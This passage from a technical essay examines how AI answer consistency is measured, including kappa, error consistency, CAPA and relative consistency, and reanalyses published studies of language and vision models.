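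Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. When a model is equally accurate on two wordings, as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Above 50% accuracy, there are fewer wrong answers than right ones, so the same number of changes is a larger share of the wrong answers. A model that is 90% accurate on both wordings, with 5% of questions changing in each direction, loses 5.6% of its right answers and changes at least half of its wrong ones. On the plausible-cause test, GPT-3.5 was at least 79% accurate in every version, so some gap was expected however the model worked. The finding is more informative for tasks with low accuracy, where arithmetic doesn't guarantee a gap.

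Another of their experiments supports the conclusion more directly. GPT-3.5 was almost 4% more accurate on the birth years of Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than on average across the five languages. The model did relatively better when asked about a country's writers in that country's language, in every case except Italian writers. One would expect this if the model had learned some facts separately in each language.

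On the Olympic skiing questions, however, the model repeated many of its wrong answers when the question was paraphrased in English. It gave the same answer 61.5% of the time, but at most 38% of its answers were correct, so at least 23.5% of the questions received the same wrong answer twice. That is at least 38% of the questions it got wrong. Random guesses among all skiers would almost never match, so by Ohmer and colleagues' argument, the repeated errors are evidence of some shared representation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when the model changed its answer, it usually named another medallist from the same event or the winner of a similar one. If each question had only three plausible wrong answers, unrelated errors would match a third of the time.

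Recent models repeat many of their errors too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 800 questions about finance, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants for each. For each question, they scored the agreement between all the answers from 0 to 1. The score was at least 0.8 for 60% of the wrong answers, and the same data imply that it was at least 0.8 for 93% of the correct ones.

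Zhang and colleagues report that in 77.7% of these highly consistent errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer every time. Their other figures suggest a share nearer 96%, because errors with a score of at least 0.8 make up 5.24% of all observations and errors with a perfect score make up 5.05%. The two shares are hard to reconcile, but under either one most of these errors are stable.

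Theproportion of errors that are highly consistent should not be confused with the proportion of highly consistent answers that are errors. Although 60% of errors were highly consistent, 94% of highly consistent answers were correct, compared with 66% of the remaining answers. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain.

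The study also shows that different models share errors, which weakens the argument from shared errors. If the two models had made errors independently, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 items they had in common. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of these both were consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare only the 159 with the expected 45, which gives a ratio of 3.54, but the like-for-like comparison is between 282 and 45, which gives a ratio above six. Two separate models have no common representation in the sense that Ohmer and colleagues mean. Their errors may coincide because some questions are hard, an option is tempting, or both models learned from similar text. Any of these could also make one model repeat an error across two wordings.

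### Comparing all answers with accurate ones

When a question with a single right answer is asked in two wordings, two correct answers must agree. Consistency given a correct first answer is therefore the model's accuracy on the second wording, measured on the questions it got right in the first. On a test with two options, two wrong answers must also agree, so consistency given that both are wrong is 100% for every model.

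When answers are free text, a question can have several acceptable ones. For example, a model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds can truthfully say that nothing happens, or that the seeds provide vitamins and minerals. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) made an early comparison of consistency over all answers with consistency over accurate answers only. They paraphrased the questions in TruthfulQA and used a trained classifier to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with other models and a different paraphrasing method.

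| Model | Year of study | Consistency, all answers | Consistency, accurate answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 2022 | 27.7% | 21.4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 2022 | 37.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 2022 | 62.2% | 71.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | 2023 | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 2023 | 43.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 2023 | 20.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 2023 | 53.9% | 60.4% |

The two GPT-3 models were more consistent when they were accurate, while most of the weaker models were less consistent when accurate. Weak models may more reliably repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA's questions invite than give the true answers. The comparison is rough, since both accuracy and agreement were scored automatically and the 2022 study tested GPT-3 on only 100 questions.

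Both papers conclude that consistency and accuracy are uncorrelated, but their evidence is narrow. The 2022 paper bases the claim on the answers of one weak model, OPT-2.7B, for which correlations between consistency and accuracy measures ranged from −0.25 to 0.11. The 2023 paper reports a correlation of 0.44 for text-davinci-003 between one of its accuracy measures and the consistency measure that best matched human judgement.

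### The potemkin rate

Researchers can also condition on success at one task and measure performance on another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). A person who can define a haiku can normally recognise one, so exams for people often treat a good definition as a sign of understanding. To test whether this holds for models, the paper measures the potemkin rate, which is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong, given that it defined the concept correctly.

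In the classification task, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. Guessing would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to give a guesser a potemkin rate of 1. The average potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing new examples and editing existing ones. Only the classification rate is doubled, so the models made fewer errors in classification (27.5%) than in the other two tasks (40%), even though classification has the highest potemkin rate.

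Conditioning on correct definitions has little effect on these numbers, because the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. If the questions were spread evenly over the concepts, a potemkin rate of 0.40 would correspond to an overall error rate between 38% and 43%, however the models did on the concepts they defined wrongly. The potemkin rate is therefore close to an ordinary error rate on the second task.

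Mancoridis and colleagues also measured inconsistency more directly. They asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the second answer contradicts the original request. If half the requests are for non-examples, a model that always answers "yes" scores 1, the same as one that guesses at random.

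GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had almost the same potemkin rate in classification, 0.53 and 0.54, but their incoherence scores were 0.64 and 0.09. Gemini 2.0 often applied concepts wrongly, yet it rarely contradicted itself about its own examples. So a high potemkin rate doesn't show that a model is inconsistent in this sense.

### Rules whose premises the model accepts

A logical rule counts as satisfied whenever its premises are false, so a model can break few rules by accepting few premises. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* therefore defines two violation rates. The global rate is the fraction of all cases in which the model breaks a rule. The conditional rate is the same fraction among only the cases in which the model accepts the premises.

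The paper reports both rates for BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to label the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Each case consisted of three image captions, P, H and Z. The model was then trained further with a penalty for breaking the rules.

| Rule | Global rate, before and after | Conditional rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z, so P entails Z | 0.7%, 0.2% | 16.0%, 15.1% |
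| P entails H, H contradicts Z, so P contradicts Z | 1.8%, 0.2% | 49.6%, 46.5% |
| P is neutral to H, H entails Z, so P doesn't contradict Z | 1.2%, 0.2% | 9.0%, 1.8% |
| P is neutral to H, H contradicts Z, so P doesn't entail Z | 1.0%, 0.1% | 9.3%, 4.8% |

On the second rule, the global rate fell to a ninth of its original value, but the conditional rate hardly changed. The figures imply that the model accepted this rule's premises in about 3.6% of cases before the extra training and 0.4% afterwards. It had learned to answer "neutral" for 84% of sentence pairs, up from 60%. Many of the extra "neutral" answers may have been right, since the captions were random sentences on the same topic, and accuracy on the labelled tests didn't fall. Still, a reader who saw only the global rate would think the model had learned the second rule.

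The conditional rate also depends on how often a model uses each label. Before the extra training, BERT labelled 19% of the pairs of P and Z as contradictions and 21% as entailments. If these labels had been unrelated to the premises, BERT would have broken the second rule 81% of the time and the fourth 21% of the time, because the second requires a contradiction and the fourth only forbids an entailment. The observed rates of 49.6% and 9.3% therefore exaggerate the difference in how well the model follows the two rules.

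### How conditioning selects the questions

Conditioning on a correct first answer selects for easy questions. Suppose a test asks each question in two wordings. Half the questions are so easy that a model always gets them right, and on the other half it has an independent 40% chance of being right with each wording. Its accuracy is 70%. Of the questions it gets right the first time, 71% are easy ones, so it gets 83% of them right the second time. This is well above the 70% expected if the answers were unrelated, even though the model's answers to the two wordings of any hard question are independent.

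The group also includes answers that were right by luck. Faghih and colleagues report how often a right answer to the original wording turns into a wrong majority answer across all wordings, and how often the reverse happens. Qwen-3 8B got 3.0% of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, about 34 questions, but its majority answer was right on only 1.5%, so at least about half of its original right answers were lost. When a model is rarely right, many of its right answers depend on one favourable wording, and a new wording will usually produce fewer of them.

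Faghih and colleagues note that conditioning on a right original answer reveals larger failures than the overall mismatch rate does. If accuracy is the same on both sides of the comparison, this can happen only when accuracy is below 50%. Equal accuracy means that as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the share of right answers lost is larger than the share of all questions that switch only if fewer than half the answers are right.

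Comparing models raises a further problem, because each model is right on a different set of questions. Suppose model A always answers the easy half of a test correctly and never the hard half. Model B also gets every easy question right, and has an independent 60% chance of answering each wording of a hard question correctly. A's second answer is correct 100% of the time when its first is correct, compared with 85% for B. But B answers both wordings correctly for 68% of all questions, compared with 50% for A. B's conditional score is lower because it includes hard questions, which A's score excludes because A never gets them right.

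Conditioning on errors excludes the easy questions but leaves few questions to count. If a model with 90% accuracy took a test of 1,000 four-option questions twice, it would miss only 10 questions both times if its two sets of answers were unrelated, and it could not miss more than 100 both times. If half the errors on 10 questions match, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%, which includes the 1/3 expected by chance. With 100 questions, it runs from 40% to 60%. Adding variants of the same questions doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues have 2,014 wrong observations, but they counted each question many times, under different kinds of change and in six test configurations. At an error rate of 8.7%, their 800 questions would give only about 70 distinct errors per model.

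Researchers can make the comparison fairer by scoring only the questions that every model gets wrong in both wordings. The models are then compared on the same questions, and on a four-option test with evenly spread errors the chance value is 1/3 for all of them. However, each additional model can only shrink the set, and the result describes the hardest questions instead of the whole test. The two models in Zhang and colleagues' study were both wrong on 6.6% of their common items. In the earlier study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, only about 1% of the questions were missed by every model.

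The remaining questions are also the most likely to have a faulty answer key, a problem already seen in the MMLU-Pro study. If the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer appears to repeat an error.

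## Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Conditioning on right or wrong answers leaves out part of the test. Another approach uses every question. It estimates how often two unrelated sets of answers would agree and subtracts that from the observed agreement. The usual statistic is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories.

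### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people label 100 customer reviews. The first labels 50 positive, 30 neutral and 20 negative. The second labels 40 positive, 40 neutral and 20 negative. They give the same label to 68 reviews.

If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "positive" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, "neutral" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and "negative" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.36. The observed agreement exceeds it by 0.32, while perfect agreement would exceed it by 0.64. Kappa is the ratio of these two numbers, in this case 0.5:

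kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the two people always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so a kappa of 0.5 means they disagree half as often as expected by chance.

Cohen's chance agreement depends only on how often each person uses each label, so calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

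### Error consistency in people and vision networks

Geirhos and colleagues adapted kappa to tasks that have right answers. Two observers classify the same images, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong, regardless of the number of categories. Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent, *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their accuracies. Putting these into Cohen's formula gives error consistency. Two observers who are each 80% accurate have a chance agreement of 0.68, so if their observed agreement is 0.80, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

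The measure is based on the idea that two systems using the same strategy should fail on the same images. However, shared errors don't prove a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same errors.

In 2020 the researchers compared how ten people and 16 standard image-recognition networks sorted three sets of altered images into 16 categories. One set had 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The second had 160 line drawings, and the third had 160 silhouettes. In all three experiments the networks agreed with each other more than the people did. The highest error consistency, 0.793, was between two networks of different design.

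Agreement between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture. On the conflicting images, agreement averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a common network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

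Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *LAION-C* with 58 later models, 19 people and six new kinds of image distortion. The best models now matched or beat the best people in accuracy, but error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models.

### Two wordings put to one model

A researcher can apply the formula to a single model by asking it the same questions in two wordings and treating the two sets of answers as if they came from two observers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 720 right in the first wording, 700 right in the second, and 640 right in both. It gets 80 right only in the first wording, 60 right only in the second, and 220 wrong in both.

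- Observed agreement is 0.640 + 0.220 = 0.860.
- Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.588.
- Kappa is (0.860 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.66.

The earlier comparison of GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 0.6B on school mathematics used the same calculation in another form. Their mismatch rates were 27% and 37% of what unrelated answers would give, so their kappas are 0.73 and 0.63.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a probability of copying when two sets of answers are equally accurate. Here the second set copies each result, right or wrong, from the first with probability *p*, and is otherwise independent with the same accuracy. Agreement is then *p* plus (1 − *p*) times chance agreement. Subtracting chance agreement and rescaling leaves exactly *p*. Real models need not work this way, but one that repeated its earlier result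 on 66% of questions and answered the rest independently with the same accuracy would have a kappa of 0.66.

A kappa above zero is easy to reach when a model answers the same questions twice, because some questions are harder than others and this alone produces agreement. Studies of vision models use the kappa between pairs of people as an upper reference point. For a comparison of two wordings, a natural equivalent is the kappa between two runs with identical wording. If that kappa is 0.70 and the kappa between wordings is 0.66, rewording the questions adds little to the variation already present between runs.

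A model that always gives the same answer can still get a perfect score for error consistency. ELECTRA-small called every sentence pair "equivalent" and was right on the same 68.4% of pairs before and after each change, so its error consistency is 1. ELECTRA-large was far more accurate, but if its accuracy stayed at 87.7% after each change, its scores are only 0.66 and 0.83. Cohen's original kappa would at least reveal the problem with ELECTRA-small, because a model that uses only one label has a chance agreement of 100%, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

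### Unequal accuracies

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on one wording and 60% accurate on another. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. By the limits on raw agreement, the two sets of answers can agree in correctness on at most 70% of questions. This happens when the model gets every question right in the first wording that it gets right in the second. The highest possible kappa is therefore

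(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

No model with these accuracies could have a kappa above 0.29, but a reader who assumes the maximum is 1 would call that a weak result. Kappa removes the agreement that independent answers would produce, but its possible range still depends on accuracy.

| Accuracies | Chance agreement | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
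| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.51 | −0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 and 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.27 |

The same gap in accuracy lowers the maximum kappa more when accuracies are high. A gap of five points lowers it only to 0.90 when accuracies are around 60%, but to 0.27 when they are 99% and 94%. A model's accuracy is usually similar across two wordings of the same questions, so kappa is safer for comparing wordings than for comparing models. But for a very accurate model, even a small change in accuracy between wordings can keep kappa low.

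Klein and colleagues show that if only one set of answers is entirely correct, kappa is 0 regardless of the other set's accuracy. If a model answers every question correctly in both wordings, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula again divides zero by zero.

Klein and colleagues also extend their copying model to unequal accuracies. Kappa is then the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracies and on which set is the original. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, a kappa of 0.29 means either that the less accurate set copied two thirds of its results from the more accurate one, or that the more accurate set copied a quarter of its results from the less accurate one. If the original set is 50% accurate, the factor is 1 and kappa equals the copying probability.

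These limits are easy to overlook. Goel and colleagues compare two definitions of chance agreement using an example in which two models with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 agree on half of a set of two-option questions. Models with these accuracies can agree on at most 40% of the questions, so the example is impossible.

The limits also affect the 2020 comparison of people and networks. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, people identified the shape correctly 78% of the time on average and ResNet-50 only 18%, so ResNet-50's average kappa with the ten people could not have exceeded about 0.12. The observed 0.068 was more than half that maximum. On line drawings, people were right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 14%, so kappa could not have been much above zero (the maximum was about 0.05).

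People were much closer to each other in accuracy. Their average maximum on the conflicting images was about 0.77, and the observed 0.331 was 43% of it. By this measure, ResNet-50 agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other. Dividing by the maximum is only one possible adjustment, but the gap between 0.068 and 0.331 reflects accuracy as well as which images each observer got wrong. The conclusion that people and networks work differently is still plausible, because such a large difference in accuracy is evidence for it.

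### Accuracy and human-like errors in recent models

Athreya and Malladi make the current case for kappa. Because high overlap mostly reflects high accuracy, they use kappa to test whether two observers find the same items hard, and they rewrite it as a rescaled covariance:

kappa = 2 × covariance of correctness / (1 − chance agreement)

For two wordings, the covariance is the share of questions the model gets right in both, minus the product of the two accuracies. In the example of 1,000 questions, it is 0.640 − 0.504 = 0.136. Doubling this and dividing by 0.412 gives 0.66 again. The covariance is positive when the model tends to get the same questions right in both wordings.

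Their study tested 45 vision models on four tasks about how people group what they see. The models had to recognise objects from silhouettes, pick the odd one out of three colours, pick the odd one out of three objects, and count the colours in a scatterplot. Fifteen of the models only convert images into numerical representations. The other 30 answer in text, and 23 of those are closed commercial systems.

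The paper reports kappa only for the silhouette task, because no other task had both an answer key and the individual answers of ten people. The researchers used 80 images and compared each model with the share of people who recognised each image. Kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the average kappa between people. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of that value. All four were closed systems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For 37% of pairs of models, ranking by accuracy gave a different order from ranking by kappa. Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. They argue that the gap is not an artefact of measurement, because accuracy does not determine the covariance.

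This argument goes too far because accuracy also limits the covariance. The covariance cannot exceed the lower accuracy multiplied by the error rate of the more accurate observer. This limit shrinks to zero as the more accurate observer approaches 100% accuracy. People averaged 71.9% on these silhouettes, so a model with 95% accuracy could reach a kappa of at most 0.24 with them, less than half the average of 0.489 between pairs of people. Any model with accuracy above about 89% would fall short of that average, even if it failed only on images that nobody recognised.

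A model can look less human because it makes too few errors to share. The limit doesn't explain low kappas among models only slightly more accurate than people, so the paper's conclusion is more convincing for those models. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare models with similar accuracy, or report each model's kappa beside the maximum its accuracy allows.

### Probabilities and specific wrong answers

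Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Suppose two models are wrong on the same half of the questions in a four-option multiple-choice test but never choose the same wrong option. Their error consistency is 1, although they give different answers to half the questions.

Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to distinguish such errors. It also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice. If one model assigns 51% and 49% to two options and another assigns 49% and 51%, they choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

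To calculate observed agreement on one question, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the overall observed agreement. Chance agreement comes from the multiple-choice formula given earlier, with average probabilities in place of accuracies. Cohen's formula then combines observed and chance agreement to give CAPA.

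When probabilities are unavailable, CAPA uses 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other option. On two-option tests, this version is identical to error consistency. For the two models that are wrong on the same half of a four-option test but choose different wrong answers, observed agreement is 0.50 and chance agreement is 0.33, so CAPA is 0.25, while error consistency is 1.

For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues assume that two unrelated wrong answers never match, so chance agreement is *a*₁*a*₂. This assumption suits the mathematics results of GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 0.6B better, because those mismatch rates compared the answers themselves. It gives kappas of 0.74 and 0.72, compared with 0.73 and 0.63 using chance agreement in correctness. Both sets of kappas are somewhat too high, because the answer to the original wording counts towards the majority answer.

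CAPA can be 0 when computed from probabilities, even if rewording has no effect on the model. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every two-option question, in both wordings. Observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, chance agreement is also 0.52, and CAPA is therefore 0. This correctly describes answers sampled from those probabilities, because they would often differ between wordings. But comparing the probabilities directly is a better way to test whether wording affects the model.

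Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study 130 language models on two broad tests, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More capable models were more similar to each other, even after accounting for their accuracy. Similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

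Part of the increase could come from capable models putting more of their probability on one option, which can raise their CAPA even when their top choices agree no more than before. But the researchers report consistent trends with other similarity measures, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this finding with a different method. It counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, across 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models did so more often.

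CAPA assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options, which is doubtful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose two equally accurate models fail independently of each other on a four-option test, but choose the same wrong option 87% of the time when both fail. Their CAPA would be 0.20 instead of 0 at 50% accuracy, but only 0.03 at 90% accuracy. The assumption therefore inflates similarity mainly among weak models, so a constant tendency to choose the same wrong options cannot explain why similarity rises with capability.

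All these results compare different models with each other. They suggest that capable models increasingly share errors, but they don't suggest that each model answers more consistently when someone rewords a question.

### The number of questions needed

Kappa is also much less precise than accuracy for the same number of questions. When accuracy is high, kappa depends mostly on a few errors, so moving two or three of them can change it considerably.

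Klein and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty by bootstrapping. The researcher randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, keeping both answers to each question together, and calculates kappa for that sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappas form a confidence interval.

They also simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 questions, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly equal to the difference between people and networks in an earlier study of distorted images. The intervals were wider when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. In small samples at those extremes, kappa was also too low on average, because in some samples one observer made no errors, which made kappa 0.

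The standard large-sample formula for kappa gives similar figures. The table shows the width of the 95% interval for two equally accurate sets of answers with a true kappa of 0.5.

| Questions | 75% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A test needs about four times as many questions at 95% accuracy as at 75% to reach the same precision. The formula is least reliable in the top right corner, where a model would make only eight errors per wording on a 160-question test.

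Klein and colleagues then reanalysed Model-VS-Human, a 2021 benchmark that compares 52 vision networks with people on 17 kinds of distorted image. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Across the bootstrap samples, the average Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.88. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, so about 94% of pairs kept their order, although the paper reports 88%. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, the estimated intervals were so wide that any of the top ten networks could have been second in error consistency.

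They advise researchers to use at least 1,000 questions per observer, report confidence intervals, and test whether differences are statistically significant. They also suggest choosing material on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. In their theory, 50% is best for the reference observer, because kappa then equals the copying probability whatever the other observer's accuracy, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard. Motivation isn't a concern with a language model, so a researcher testing two wordings could choose harder questions. The resulting kappa would measure the model's consistency on those questions, and might be different for the easier ones its users ask.

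## Ranking a model against equally accurate ones

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. Johnson and Marasović instead rank a model's bundle consistency against that of imaginary models with the same number of correct answers, scattered at random over the test. Relative consistency is the share of these imaginary models that have no more fully correct bundles than the real model. A score of 50% is ordinary, and a score near 100% means that random scattering almost never produces a more consistent model.

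### Counting the arrangements

Suppose a test has five bundles of two questions, and a model answers eight of the ten questions correctly. There are 45 ways to place its two errors. In five of them, both errors fall in the same bundle, which leaves four bundles fully correct. In the other 40, the errors fall in different bundles, which leaves three. A model with four fully correct bundles has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model with three has 40/45, or 89%. Ties count in the model's favour, so even the worst possible result can get a high score on a very small test.

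In general, let a test have *n* bundles of two questions, and let the model answer *A* of the 2*n* questions correctly. The number of full bundles, *f*, can take any value within the limits given earlier, from *A* − *n* (or zero) to *A*/2. The number of arrangements with exactly *f* full bundles is

arrangements(*f*) = C(*n*, *f*) × C(*n* − *f*, *A* − 2*f*) × 2^(*A* − 2*f*)

The first factor chooses the full bundles, which use up 2*f* of the correct answers. The remaining *A* − 2*f* must go to different bundles, or they would create another full one, and the second factor chooses those bundles. The power of 2 chooses which of the two questions is right in each. There are C(2*n*, *A*) arrangements in all, so

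relative consistency = [arrangements(*f*) + arrangements for every smaller number of full bundles] / C(2*n*, *A*)

The paper's abstract describes the score the other way round, as the probability that an equally accurate model would be more consistent, but the formula and all the published results use the definition given here.

Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with 100 bundles. A model with 130 correct answers and 45 full bundles has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while a model with 150 correct answers and 55 full bundles has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The more accurate model ranks lower because it has fewer full bundles than its correct answers would produce on average if they were scattered at random. With *A* correct answers across *n* bundles of two questions, the first question in a bundle is right with probability *A*/2*n*, and the second is then right with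 probability (*A* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). Multiplying these probabilities by the number of bundles gives an average of 42.1 full bundles for 130 correct answers and 56.2 for 150. The first model has about three more full bundles than its average, and the second has about one fewer.

Most arrangements lie close to the average. With 130 correct answers, the standard deviation is only about 2.3 full bundles. Johnson and Marasović therefore argue that a gain of five points in bundle consistency at the same accuracy is substantial. They agree that anyone picking a model to use should choose the second. Relative consistency is meant for researchers who want to know which training method makes a model more likely to answer related questions correctly together.

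### Earlier studies reanalysed

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly edit questions from ten standard language tests, usually so that the right answer changed. Johnson and Marasović recalculated four of the results. Two of them had almost the same bundle consistency, 17.3% for a parser, which analyses sentence grammar, and 17.6% for a model on ROPES, a reading test about causes and effects. But relative consistency was close to 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model. The parser was right on 55.3% of individual items, so scattering its correct answers at random would have produced about 31% fully correct bundles. The ROPES model was right on only 40.1%, which would have produced about 16%.

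The parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends in "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". According to Gardner and colleagues, the parser almost always made the same choice regardless of the phrase, so it tended to get one sentence of each pair right. Like the model that always answers "Marsilea", a parser that never changed its choice would have no full bundles, so it would rank at the bottom on relative consistency.

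Bundles of paraphrases don't offer this protection. In *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), crowdworkers edited Wikipedia passages that contain a negation by paraphrasing the negated statement, changing its scope (what is negated), or removing the negation. They then answered the same questions about each version. A baseline that always answers "No" was right 47.8% of the time. It was right on both the original and the paraphrase for 51.5% of questions, but on both the original and the version without negation for only 8.7%. If its correct answers were scattered at random, both figures would be roughly 23%, so among equally accurate models this baseline would rank near the top on paraphrases and near the bottom on removed negations. High relative consistency on paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the passage.

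The second reanalysis concerns training methods. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on each question separately and trained it further with one of two methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the other answers in the bundle. Contrastive estimation makes the model favour the correct pairing of question and answer over the incorrect pairings in the same bundle. On ROPES, unlikelihood training raised accuracy from 65.7% to 68.3% and bundle consistency from 52.1% to 55.6%. Contrastive estimation raised them to 76.6% and 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100% for all three models. Johnson and Marasović conclude that the new methods improved both scores without weakening the tendency to answer consistently.

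Dua and colleagues also report results on comparison questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts. With contrastive estimation, accuracy was 77.4% and bundle consistency was 87.3%. Bundle consistency can't exceed accuracy on the same questions, so the two figures must cover different sets and can't be used to calculate relative consistency.

For the third reanalysis, Johnson and Marasović ran new experiments on CondaQA with a question-answering model in two sizes. They compared ordinary training, contrastive estimation, and mixtures of the two. With the smaller model, moving from pure contrastive estimation to an equal mixture raised bundle consistency on removed negations from 43.4% to 44.4%, but relative consistency fell from 26.6% to 19.4%. Accuracy had risen by more than enough to explain the gain in bundle consistency. On changes of scope, moving from ordinary training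 to the equal mixture left bundle consistency at 42.9% but raised relative consistency from 17.1% to 30.4%. They suggest that the model no longer answered a few individual questions correctly but had not lost any complete bundle.

These differences are very small in absolute terms. The published percentages fit a test of 196 bundles, so the rise from 17.1% to 30.4% came from losing two correct answers out of 392. One score also seems to contain a rounding mistake. For another mixture, the published accuracy on changes of scope corresponds to 261 correct answers, but the published relative consistency of 42.4% matches 260. With 261, the relative consistency would be about 34%, so a single answer moves the score by eight points.

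### A percentile is not an effect size

Relative consistency shows how rarely random scattering would match a result, but not how far the result is from chance. For that, write *a* for accuracy and *c* for bundle consistency, both as proportions. If the model is equally accurate on originals and edits, unrelated answers would fill a share *a*² of the bundles, and the largest possible share is *a*. The effect size is the observed excess divided by the largest possible excess:

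effect size = (*c* − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

The measure is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when the model always gets both questions right or both wrong. When the accuracies are equal, it equals kappa. Its numerator is the covariance that Athreya and Malladi use.

| Test and model | Bundles | Accuracy | Bundle consistency | Relative consistency | Effect size | Position in possible range |
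|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 130 correct | 100 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Illustration, 150 correct | 100 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 37.1% | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | near 0% | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 97.6% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| ROPES, Gardner and colleagues | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% | 0.06 | 0.44 |
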